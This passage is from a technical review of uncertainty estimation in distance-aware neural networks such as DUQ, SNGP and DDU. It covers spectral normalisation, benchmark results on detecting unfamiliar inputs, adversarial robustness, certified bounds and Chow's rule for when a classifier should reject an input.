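It is not clear why the two-sided penalty works, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation "speculative". The penalty controls how the output changes along the gradient but has no effect at right angles to it. For example, the function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, yet it gives the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1000) the same value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a network could still discard differences in many directions.

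The gradient penalty may help partly because the RBF unit is flat at its centroid. If training moved every drone example exactly onto the drone centroid, the gradient there would be zero and the penalty would increase, so the penalty would stop training examples from bunching up completely. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that such bunching is a problem on CIFAR-10, where the pictures within a class vary widely.

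Sensitivity to changes in the input is not always desirable. Van Amersfoort and colleagues consider a label that depends only on the sign of x₁, with training values of x₂ near zero. A network should treat a new input with x₂ = 1000 as unfamiliar if x₂ is a medical measurement, but it is right to ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data do not show which case applies. Forcing a network to represent irrelevant changes can also make classification harder. On CIFAR-10, a penalty weight of 0.5 lowered accuracy from 94.2 to 93.2 per cent.

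This makes λ hard to choose. Tuning for accuracy would favour no penalty, and tuning on unfamiliar inputs requires examples of them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that nobody has a suitable test set for, say, MRI scans that show a new type of disease. On CIFAR-10 they instead chose the value that best separated the network's correct answers from its mistakes on familiar pictures. This needs no unfamiliar data, but it assumes that a network good at detecting its mistakes is also good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

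The penalty has also caused trouble in larger networks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, or on ImageNet. It attributes this to the gradient penalty, which it replaces with spectral normalisation. Even then, the RBF layer first had to be trained on top of an already trained network, and training the whole network together required careful settings. However, Liu and colleagues trained DUQ with the penalty on CIFAR-100, using a different network, and its accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points below that of an ordinary classifier.

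### Spectral normalisation

SNGP constrains the weights of the earlier layers. It relies on residual blocks, which many modern networks use. Each block outputs its input x plus a correction g(x). If the correction always changes more slowly than the input, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs.

A one-dimensional residual block can map different inputs to the same output. Suppose the block outputs x + g(x), where g(x) = max(0, −wx) is a ReLU with a weight of −w. When w is 1, the output is zero for every negative x, so the distances between negative inputs are lost. If w is 0.5 instead, the output for negative x is 0.5x, which halves those distances but keeps the inputs distinct.

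In a real block, w becomes a matrix W. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Spectral normalisation estimates this norm at each training step and, if the norm is larger than a chosen bound c, multiplies W by c divided by the norm. For example, if the norm is 4 and the bound is 0.5, every entry of W is divided by 8.

Programs estimate the norm by power iteration. They multiply a vector by W and then by the transpose of W, rescale the result and repeat, which gradually turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. Because the weights change only slightly at each training step, a program can start from the previous step's vector and usually needs just one repetition. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) note that this method can be exact for fully connected layers and for convolutions that cover one pixel at a time. Larger convolutions need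 an approximation.

The residual connection is essential because, without the added x, limiting the weights sets only an upper limit on distances, and a block could still shrink every input to the same point. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which also relies on spectral normalisation, found that the features of familiar digits and unfamiliar clothing overlapped in two older types of network without residual connections.

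### How much does the limit guarantee?

Liu and colleagues state the guarantee as a proposition. Suppose that a network consists of residual blocks, that inputs and features have the same number of dimensions, and that no correction g changes by more than α times the distance between its inputs, where α is at most 1. For two inputs a distance d apart, the triangle inequality then keeps the outputs of one block between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. With B blocks, the limits become

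L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B

With ten blocks and α = 0.5, distances may shrink to 0.001 of their original size or grow 58-fold. The table shows the ten-block limits for other values of α. The last column shows how many times further apart one pair of inputs must be than another for the proposition to guarantee that the first pair's features are also further apart.

| α | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor | Ratio needed to guarantee the order |
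|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,049 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | No guarantee |

With α = 0.5, a balloon could be 59,000 times as far from the training data as an ordinary drone and still end up no further away in feature space. This is the worst case, in which every block shrinks the balloon's distance as much as it can and stretches the drone's as much as it can. Real networks may do much better, but the proposition does not guarantee it. The proposition also allows α = 1, where L₁ is zero and the distance between different inputs can shrink to nothing.

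A small α gives a stronger guarantee but a weaker network, because as α approaches zero, each block does little more than copy its input and the network has little room to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore regard strict preservation of distance as "both impossible and likely undesirable". It is impossible because image classifiers typically reduce thousands of pixel values to a few hundred or a few thousand features, so they have to discard some information. This means they do not meet the proposition's condition on dimensions, which appears in the 2022 version but not in the 2020 one.

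The guarantee does not hold at the settings in common use. In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues choose c by its performance on validation data, which are familiar examples held back from training. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use a bound of 6.0 for SNGP in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, with 1,024 random features and one power iteration per step. If α were 6, there would be no lower limit, and ten blocks could stretch distances by a factor of 280 million. A bound of 6 would also allow the one-dimensional block that collapses all negative inputs.

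A block's actual stretch can be above or below the bound. Many blocks contain two or three weight matrices, whose stretch factors multiply. Most also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned weight. With a weight of 1, this stretches differences tenfold in a feature whose spread is 0.1, and shrinks them in a feature whose spread is large. Liu and colleagues give this rescaling as a reason to keep c adjustable. The 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues extends the limit to batch normalisation, which SNGP leaves unconstrained. But in most applications, experiments rather than the proposition justify the use of spectral normalisation.

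Even a network that satisfied every condition might preserve the wrong distance. Limits on weights control the straight-line distance between lists of numbers, which for images means comparing them pixel by pixel. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads a network to preserve meaningful differences instead, because the upper limit makes the network less sensitive to meaningless pixel changes. This does not follow, because the same limit applies to meaningful changes of the same size.

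### Measuring distance after training

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* argues that a network with well-spaced features does not need a special output layer. Its method, known as DDU, trains a softmax network with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It then passes the training data through the finished network and fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, using their mean μ_c and their covariance S_c, a matrix that records how the features vary together. The score of a new input is its density under these distributions:

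q(x) = [sum over classes c of (share of class c) × N(h(x); μ_c, S_c)]

N is the Gaussian density, and a low q(x) indicates that the input is unfamiliar. The softmax output still determines the class, so the change does not affect accuracy. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that this simple score detected unfamiliar images better than DUQ and SNGP did.

The Gaussian density depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a class relative to the spread of that class:

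M_c(x)² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Suppose the features of drones vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A point 2 units from the mean is 1 standard deviation away if it lies in the first direction but 4 if it lies in the second, although the Euclidean distance is the same in both cases.

Density and Mahalanobis distance can rank inputs differently, because a widely spread class has a low density even at its centre. For example, drones and birds might be equally common classes with two features each, with standard deviations of 1 for drones and 3 for birds. A bird at the centre of its class then has the same density as a drone 2.1 standard deviations from the centre of its own. A single threshold on density would therefore reject more birds than drones. A threshold on Mahalanobis distance would reject the same proportion of each class if their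 features followed Gaussian distributions.

In 2018, Lee and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance with a single covariance matrix for all classes and a network trained without constraints on its features. According to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, their good results depended on making small changes to each input, combining scores from several layers and tuning with unfamiliar examples. The paper suggests that these steps may have been necessary because the features were poorly spaced.

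However, a covariance matrix shared by all classes is much smaller than a set of separate ones. For a network with 2,048 features, one matrix has 4.2 million entries, while separate matrices for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would have 4.2 billion. ImageNet also has only about 1,300 training images per class. Because this is fewer than the number of features, each class's matrix would have no inverse unless engineers simplified it or added a correction. Liu and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding for tasks of this size, although DDU's tests included ImageNet.

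### Nearest neighbours

Epistemic uncertainty about an input should fall once that input joins the training set. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* argues that feature distance and density both behave this way, but the fall can be tiny when distance is measured to a class average, a weakness that nearest-neighbour scores avoid. Suppose a class has 5,000 examples with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and engineers add one example at 10. That example's Mahalanobis distance from the class mean falls only from 10 to 9.9, while its distance to the nearest training example falls to zero.

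A nearest-neighbour method stores the features of every training example and uses a new input's distance to the k-th closest one as the uncertainty. It assumes nothing about the shape of a class. Suppose half the training drones are quadcopters with features near −3 and half are fixed-wing aircraft with features near +3, so their average is 0. A method based on a centroid or a single Gaussian would give an unfamiliar object at 0 the best possible score for a drone, whereas a nearest-neighbour method would measure a distance of about 3 to the closest stored drone.

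With k = 1, one mislabelled or corrupted training image makes everything near it count as familiar. A larger k requires several similar examples, so it may reject inputs that resemble a rare but genuine case, such as an uncommon disease with three images in the training set. The method also needs more memory. With 2,048 features per image, the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet require 2.6 billion stored numbers. A plain search compares each new input with every training image, though approximate search methods are much faster.

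None of these scores repairs feature collapse, but engineers can combine them with spectral normalisation, as DDU does, or start from better features.

### Features from large pretrained models

A large model pretrained on a broad range of data is more likely to keep differences that a model trained on a narrow task would discard. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* mentioned in 2021 that training on very large data sets might produce well-spaced features without spectral normalisation, but cited limited access to such data and the expense of training as obstacles. An engineer who can obtain a pretrained model avoids both, and can leave its weights unchanged, pass the task's training images through it once, and compute Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances from the resulting features.

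In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, retraining on narrow datasets made pretrained features much worse at detecting images from other domains, which supports leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. This suggests using two sets of features, with an unchanged model to detect unfamiliar inputs and a retrained one to classify. The system then has to run both models on every input, unless the classifier is only a small layer on top of the unchanged features.

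Pretraining puts no lower limit on the distance between features, and Yang and colleagues found that pretrained features can miss new classes within a domain. A model that easily separates X-rays from photographs may give a rare disease nearly the same features as a common one. DUQ and SNGP at least train their features on the task itself, but that training can also discard information that isn't needed to tell the known classes apart.

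### Cost

Van Amersfoort and colleagues timed one round of training on a single graphics card. A softmax network took 21 seconds, DUQ without the gradient penalty took 27, DUQ with the penalty took 103, and an ensemble of five softmax networks took 105. With the penalty, DUQ therefore trained barely faster than the ensemble. Once trained, DUQ ran about four times as fast as the ensemble, though 25 per cent slower than a single softmax network.

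Running times depend heavily on the software and the task. In tests by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a softmax network took 3.9 milliseconds per image, SNGP 6.3, DUQ 8.7 and an ensemble of ten networks 38.1. On CIFAR-100, DUQ was slightly faster than SNGP. Spectral normalisation alone appeared to add over a millisecond per CIFAR-10 image, probably because of the software, since a finished network can store its rescaled weights and needs no further normalisation.

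| Method | What it changes | Training cost | Running cost | Input distance or feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | RBF output layer and gradient penalty | About 5 times softmax | 25 per cent above softmax in its authors' test, 122 per cent in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test | Encourages sensitivity to input changes, with no guarantee |
| SNGP | Gaussian process output layer and spectral normalisation | One power iteration per step and one sum over the data at the end | 33 to 60 per cent above softmax on images | Aims to preserve input distance; the guarantee requires α below 1 and equal dimensions |
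| DDU | Spectral normalisation, then one Gaussian per class | One power iteration per step and one pass to fit the Gaussians | One density calculation per class | Same as SNGP |
| Mahalanobis distance | Nothing in the network | One pass to fit means and covariance | One distance calculation per class | Only measures feature distance |
| Nearest neighbours | Nothing in the network | One pass to store features | A search through the stored features | Only measures feature distance |

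## How well do distance-aware networks recognise unfamiliar or manipulated inputs?

In tests by their inventors, distance-aware networks have usually detected unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary networks. Independent tests have produced weaker results, some of them no better than chance. There is much less evidence on manipulated inputs, and it does not show that RBF networks are immune to attack.

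### Measuring detection

Researchers test detection by training a network on one set of classes, then showing it new inputs from those classes mixed with inputs from elsewhere. They summarise the result with AUROC, which requires no fixed threshold and is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one.

A working system needs a threshold, so many researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, choose the threshold that rejects 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs that it also rejects. Other researchers, including Yang and colleagues in their work on medical images, choose the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then measure the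 share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. Both measures are called FPR95, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a figure.

An AUROC of 0.90 can mean many false alarms. If the uncertainties of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a network with this AUROC has to reject 43 per cent of familiar inputs to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. This falls to 20 per cent at an AUROC of 0.96 and 5 per cent at 0.99. Real scores can depart a long way from this pattern. In Raina and Schmah's experiments on handwritten digits, two scores tested on different sets of unfamiliar characters had almost the same AUROC, 0.883 and 0.887, but false-positive rates of 15 and 49 per cent.

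Results also depend on how unfamiliar the test inputs are. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs have little in common with it. For the drone-and-bird network, a bat would be near-OOD and a house number would be far-OOD. Researchers decide what counts as near or far when they choose the test datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues use house numbers as the far-OOD test and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 other kinds of object, as the near-OOD test.

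Inputs can also drift from the training data without changing class, for instance when fog gradually obscures a drone. The network should become less confident as its accuracy falls. The expected calibration error is a common measure of how closely confidence matches accuracy. Researchers sort predictions into buckets by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bucket, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bucket. A bucket with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 has a gap of 0.2.

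*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Ensembles of ten networks had the lowest calibration error under strong distortion, though five networks gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortion but much less well as distortion increased. These results made ensembles the standard for later single-network methods to match.

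### SNGP in its inventors' tests

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on images, text and DNA, averaging each result over ten training runs. The text came from requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services, and the unfamiliar inputs were requests for anything else. The DNA came from ten classes of bacteria, and the unfamiliar inputs came from 60 classes discovered later. The table gives the AUROC for each task. Two of its columns show networks with only one of SNGP's two changes, either spectral normalisation or a Gaussian process output layer.

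| Training data and unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary network | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | SNGP | Ensemble of ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (far) | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers (far) | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
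| Chatbot requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

SNGP did better than the ordinary network on every task. Its advantage was largest for chatbot requests and for house numbers shown to the CIFAR-100 network. On near-OOD images, it gained less than 0.01, and the ensemble did better than SNGP.

The two middle columns fit poorly with the theory behind SNGP, in which spectral normalisation should prevent feature collapse. On images, it made no difference by itself and little when added to the Gaussian process. The largest gain from adding it was 0.011, less than the typical variation of about 0.02 between training runs on that task. Perhaps collapse was mild in these networks, or the constraint was too loose to prevent it. Both changes did help on text and DNA.

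The choice of score and the use of data augmentation mattered as much as the architecture. The image results use the largest softmax probability as the score. When Liu and colleagues switched to a score that also accounts for the size of the network's raw class outputs, SNGP's AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.960 to 0.984, a larger gain than from replacing the ordinary network with SNGP. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly altered copies of its pictures (data augmentation) scored 0.958 on house numbers and 0.923 on CIFAR-100, about the same as SNGP without augmentation on the first and better on the second. Augmentation also improved SNGP's results, to 0.976 and 0.925.

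SNGP's benefit for calibration was clearer. On distorted CIFAR-100 images, the expected calibration error fell from 0.258 for the ordinary network to 0.060 for SNGP, compared with 0.146 for the ensemble. On undistorted ImageNet images, it fell from 0.032 to 0.013. Again, the Gaussian process layer accounted for most of the improvement.

The DNA task is probably the closest to practical use, because Liu and colleagues estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of the sequences in real samples may come from unknown classes. SNGP had the best AUROC of any single network on this task, but its score of 0.672 means that when a familiar sequence is compared with an unfamiliar one, the familiar one gets the higher uncertainty about a third of the time.

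### Does the uncertainty track mistakes?

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked whether single-network methods give higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones as images gradually change. They call this calibration, but it is a looser test than the expected calibration error, which compares stated confidence with accuracy. DUQ and DDU do not express their uncertainty as a probability of being right, so the test uses only the ranking of answers by uncertainty.

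The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then distorted the test pictures in 15 ways at five strengths. They also tested segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, on two sets of street scenes. One set contained real photographs with artificial distortions. The other came from a driving simulator, where they lowered the sun from midday to just below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps. Each result is the average of five training runs.

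In the next table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the comparison methods, switches off random units in a network on each of several passes and averages the predictions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, distorted | CIFAR-100, distorted | Street photographs, distorted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
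| Softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

SNGP was the best of the distance-aware methods. It outperformed softmax in three columns, but the two were practically equal in simulated driving, though Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was consistently better. DDU did worse than softmax everywhere. In the simulator it was slightly worse than guessing, even though its segmentation was nearly as accurate as that of the other networks.

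DDU measures how common an input's features are in the training data, not how likely the classifier is to be right. Suppose drones and birds are equally common and have a single feature, normally distributed with a mean of +1 for drones, −1 for birds and a standard deviation of 1 for both. At 0, where the classifier can only guess, the density is 0.242. At +1, the centre of the drone class, it is 0.226, so DDU would assign less uncertainty to the guess than to a typical drone. At +3 the density falls to 0.027, although an object there has a 0.998 probability of being a drone. Postels and colleagues give a similar explanation, pointing out that features contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, and that SNGP was the only purpose-built single-network method they tested that took its uncertainty from the predictions themselves.

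This puts DDU at a disadvantage in the test, since it is designed to use feature density to find unfamiliar inputs and softmax to find ambiguous ones. An engineer could combine the two, but feature density alone was worse than plain softmax for deciding when to trust an answer on all four tasks.

DDU also did badly in these experiments at detecting unfamiliar inputs, the task it was designed for. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Postels and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.663 for house numbers and 0.638 for CIFAR-100. SNGP scored 0.925 and 0.861, and DUQ 0.843 and 0.766. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* had reported DDU ahead of both. Differences in the networks and training settings may explain the conflict, so a published ranking may not hold for another network.

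### Does stronger regularisation help?

Strengthening the distance constraint did not consistently improve these methods in tests by Postels and colleagues. It should have done so, at least until it started to reduce accuracy, if preserving distance is what makes the methods work. The tests trained several methods on handwritten digits at different constraint strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. For DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty went with a worse ranking of right and wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.83. The correlations for DDU and SNGP were −0.30 and 0.58. The highest correlation, 0.76, was for a method that does not constrain distances but trains the network to reconstruct each input from its features. The strength of the distance constraints also did not track how well the networks detected unfamiliar inputs.

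Postels and colleagues suggest that the problem is the distance measure itself. Both the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation rely on L2 (straight-line) distance between pixel values, which is a poor indicator of whether two photographs show similar things.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and others are possible. Spectral normalisation needs residual connections to prevent collapse, and the networks in this experiment had three hidden layers of a simple type that usually lacks them. The rotations also complicate the test, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a network that confidently calls it a 9 has not missed an unfamiliar input. The experiment is better evidence against assuming that a stronger constraint helps than against distance awareness in general.

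### Recent comparisons

Some of the weakest results for distance-aware methods come from brain signals. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, studied brain–computer interfaces, which turn electrical signals from the scalp into commands for a device. A typical classifier recognises a few imagined movements, such as moving the left or right hand. If the user does something else, the device should do nothing.

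The researchers used three public data sets, each with four classes. In one of them, the participants actually made the movements. For each person, they trained a network on three classes and tested whether it could detect the fourth, leaving out each class in turn. Half of the test signals were unfamiliar. The table shows the median AUROC for six of the seven methods they compared.

| Method | 9 people, imagined movement | 12 people, real movement | 62 people, imagined movement |
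|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |

DUQ and DDU performed close to chance on all three data sets, and significantly worse overall than the other methods. This near-OOD test was hard because the unfamiliar signals came from the same person and equipment as the familiar ones, and signals for the left and right hand are roughly mirror images of each other. Mulder and colleagues also point to noise in scalp recordings, which makes a network uncertain about familiar movements too. Most methods detected unfamiliar signals better in people whose familiar movements the network could classify well. For Monte Carlo dropout on the largest data set, the rank correlation between classification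 and detection performance was 0.83. DUQ and DDU showed no clear link between the two.

However, Mulder and colleagues tested neither DUQ nor DDU with the features it was designed for. DUQ normally trains its features and RBF layer together, with a gradient penalty to keep different inputs apart, but they added the RBF layer to an already trained network with fixed weights. DDU normally applies spectral normalisation to the whole network, but they applied it to just one layer. Their results show that a distance-based score can fail completely when the features are largely unconstrained, as the theory of feature collapse predicts. The results do not show how the full methods would perform, and the study did not include SNGP.

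On larger image tasks, recent evidence also favours averaging several predictions. Hofman and colleagues used their *probly* library to compare many uncertainty methods on ImageNet under one protocol. They tested far-OOD images (textures and photographs of plants and animals) and near-OOD images from two sets chosen to be difficult. Ensembles were among the methods that clearly outperformed an ordinary network on the far-OOD images, but the ordinary network was highly competitive at rejecting familiar images that it would get wrong. Two methods that train a single network to output its own uncertainty were among the worst at both tasks. Hofman and colleagues add that the literature is hard to summarise because researchers usually test competing methods on different tasks, data sets and measures.

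Raina and Schmah compared ordinary neural networks with Bayesian ones, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one, using training sets of up to 5,000 images. Such small sets are common in medical imaging and the inspection of industrial parts. To classify an image, they drew 500 sets of weights from these ranges and averaged the outputs. With 5,000 handwritten digits for training, the best Bayesian scores averaged an AUROC of 0.96 over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.79 for a softmax score from an ordinary network. Raina and Schmah did not test any purpose-built distance-aware networks.

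Averaging predictions takes more computation. Mulder and colleagues ran each input through the network 50 times for Monte Carlo dropout and used five networks for the ensemble. A system that must respond within milliseconds on a small processor may not have time for this, which is the main practical argument for SNGP, a single-network method. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, agree that single-network methods save computation, but write that SNGP and its relatives are still less reliable than ensembles and slower than ordinary networks. They were proposing a competing method and had a reason to stress these faults. However, ensembles also ranked right and wrong answers better than SNGP in all four tests by Postels and colleagues.

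### Purpose-built networks or pretrained features?

An engineer today could skip special training and apply a simple score, such as the distance to the nearest training examples, to the features of a large pretrained model. We can't tell from these comparisons whether SNGP or DUQ would do better. Researchers would have to test them against the simple score on the same task, with equally capable models and the same near and far inputs.

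The indirect evidence suggests that the features matter more than the score. DCU, one of the methods that Postels and colleagues tested, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, much as DDU does, but first trains the network to tell individual images apart, whatever their class. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DCU had an AUROC of 0.992 for house numbers and 0.921 for CIFAR-100, compared with DDU's 0.663 and 0.638. DCU was also trained for longer and with more data augmentation, so the features may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is far larger than any that SNGP's inventors found between SNGP and an ordinary network.

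Raina and Schmah took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a tenth of the usual number. A plain softmax score then reached an average AUROC of 0.90 over four unfamiliar data sets, and the best Bayesian score averaged 0.93. This Bayesian advantage was much smaller than on handwritten digits, where the networks had no pretraining. Pretraining may not fully explain the difference, because the tasks and networks also differed. ImageNet may also contain some of the kinds of object used as unfamiliar inputs, which would make them easier to detect than objects new to both data sets.

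The two approaches can also work together. The chatbot network in the tests by Liu and colleagues was BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and SNGP raised its AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969. Distance awareness can therefore improve on softmax confidence even in a pretrained model. Nearest-neighbour distances on BERT's original features might have done as well, but the tests did not include that comparison.

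A pretrained model with a simple score is a sensible first choice for detecting far-OOD inputs. It is harder to recommend for detecting new classes within a narrow field, where Yang and colleagues found pretrained features weak. Purpose-built networks have done little better at this task.

### Are RBF networks immune to adversarial attack?

Goodfellow and colleagues remark that RBF networks have low confidence when an adversarial attack fools them. The attack may still change the answer, but the system can reject it. Cramer and Allen rely on this remark when they call RBF networks naturally immune to adversarial attacks, so the word "immune" is misleading.

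To make the network accept a wrong answer, an attack must move the features close to the wrong centroid. With DUQ's usual length scale of 0.1 and Cramer and Allen's usual threshold of 0.7, the features must be within about 0.08 of the centroid in a typical coordinate. That is a much smaller target than everything on the wrong side of a flat boundary, so the claim has some merit.

But a small target in feature space can still be easy to reach from the input. An RBF layer receives only the features, so if the earlier layers respond strongly to some tiny change in the pixels, that change can move a drone's features to the bird centroid. The network would then classify the drone as a bird with high confidence. The guarantee Hein and colleagues proved does not prevent this, because it applies only to RBF units placed directly on the inputs.

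High detection scores are weak evidence that a detector will withstand an attacker, because AUROC measures performance on inputs drawn at random from a test set, and an attacker chooses the input. A detector that catches 99.9 per cent of manipulated images may have a nearly perfect AUROC, but an attacker who can try many images needs only one that it misses.

### Detectors and informed attackers

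Some researchers add a separate detector for manipulated inputs. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) review several kinds in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. One filters the image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the network's answer changes. Filtering should remove a fine-grained manipulation but leave a real object recognisable. The method depends on choosing filters that suit the attack, and Capelli and colleagues note that attackers can design manipulations that avoid detection.

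The central problem in judging any detector is that a test against existing attacks only measures how well it handles attackers who did not know about it. An attacker who does know can look for inputs that fool the classifier and the detector at once. An RBF network's confidence also acts as a detector, so a fair test of Cramer and Allen's claim would have to assume that the attacker knows the centroids and the threshold.

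Tuning can make detectors look better than they are. One method computes Mahalanobis distances at several layers of a network and combines them with a small classifier trained on examples of unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. Capelli and colleagues treat performance as an upper bound when the classifier is trained on the same kind of data as the test, and as realistic when it is trained on a different kind, because nobody can know in advance which inputs will arrive.

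Capelli and colleagues' own method needs no such examples. It groups the activations at several layers into clusters and records how strongly each cluster is associated with each class. A manipulated drone labelled "bird" may still produce drone-like activations in the earlier layers, which would not match those of a typical bird. Capelli and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two image networks. An attacker has to satisfy more conditions when several layers are checked than with an RBF output layer, but this does not prove that no manipulation can succeed.

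### What certified bounds offer

A certified bound does provide such a proof, for small changes. It uses the upper half of the bi-Lipschitz condition, by which the features never move more than L₂ times as far as the input. Suppose a drone's features are at a distance D from the nearest point where the network would accept "bird". Then no change to the image smaller than

D / L₂

can make the network accept "bird", whatever the attacker knows.

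Bui and Liu cite a related result for two classes. If the sign of a single score decides the class, and the score never changes by more than the input does, then the absolute value of the score is a safe radius. For example, an image with a score of 0.5 keeps its class under any change of length less than 0.5.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on L₂. For a small colour image of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, with D = 10, an L₂ of 1 gives a safe radius of 10, which covers a change of about 46 brightness levels out of 255 in every value. With ten residual blocks and α = 0.5, L₂ can be as high as 58, which reduces the safe radius to 0.17, or less than one brightness level per value. With a spectral bound of 6, as in the *probly* settings for SNGP, the guarantee would be worthless.

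The bound must also hold for every input, and common training methods do not ensure this. A gradient penalty acts only on the training images, so it encourages a limit without enforcing one. Power iteration approaches a matrix's true norm from below, so a network may stretch distances more than its nominal bound allows. According to Postels and colleagues, exact calculations for convolutional layers require too much computation to be practical. A certificate would therefore need a proven upper limit for every layer of the finished network, including any batch normalisation.

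A valid certificate covers only changes below a certain size, measured pixel by pixel. A sticker on a drone or a new camera angle can change the image by far more than that. The certificate also does not show that the original answer was right. If the network has mistaken a balloon for a drone, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake when the image changes by less than the certified amount.

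## When should a network reject an input, and what does rejection cost?

An uncertainty score only changes what a system does once engineers add a rule for using it. The usual rule combines a classifier f, a confidence score κ and a threshold θ:

output(x) = f(x) if κ(x) ≥ θ; otherwise reject

The score κ can be the softmax confidence, an RBF response or the negative distance to the nearest training example. Raising the threshold θ lets fewer mistakes through but sends more cases to a person or a fallback system. Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network could reach high accuracy by rejecting most of its inputs. Accuracy on accepted inputs therefore means little without the coverage, which is the fraction of inputs the network accepts.

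### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the network should reject when

1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c

With a rejection cost of 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. If an object is a drone with probability 0.6, answering has an expected cost of 0.4, so the network should reject it. At a probability of 0.9, the expected cost is 0.1, so the network should answer. With two classes, the larger probability is at least 0.5, so the network should never reject if rejection costs 0.5 or more.

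A network can decide whether to reject an input without estimating the exact probability that its prediction is correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where the decision depends only on whether this probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 have the same result.

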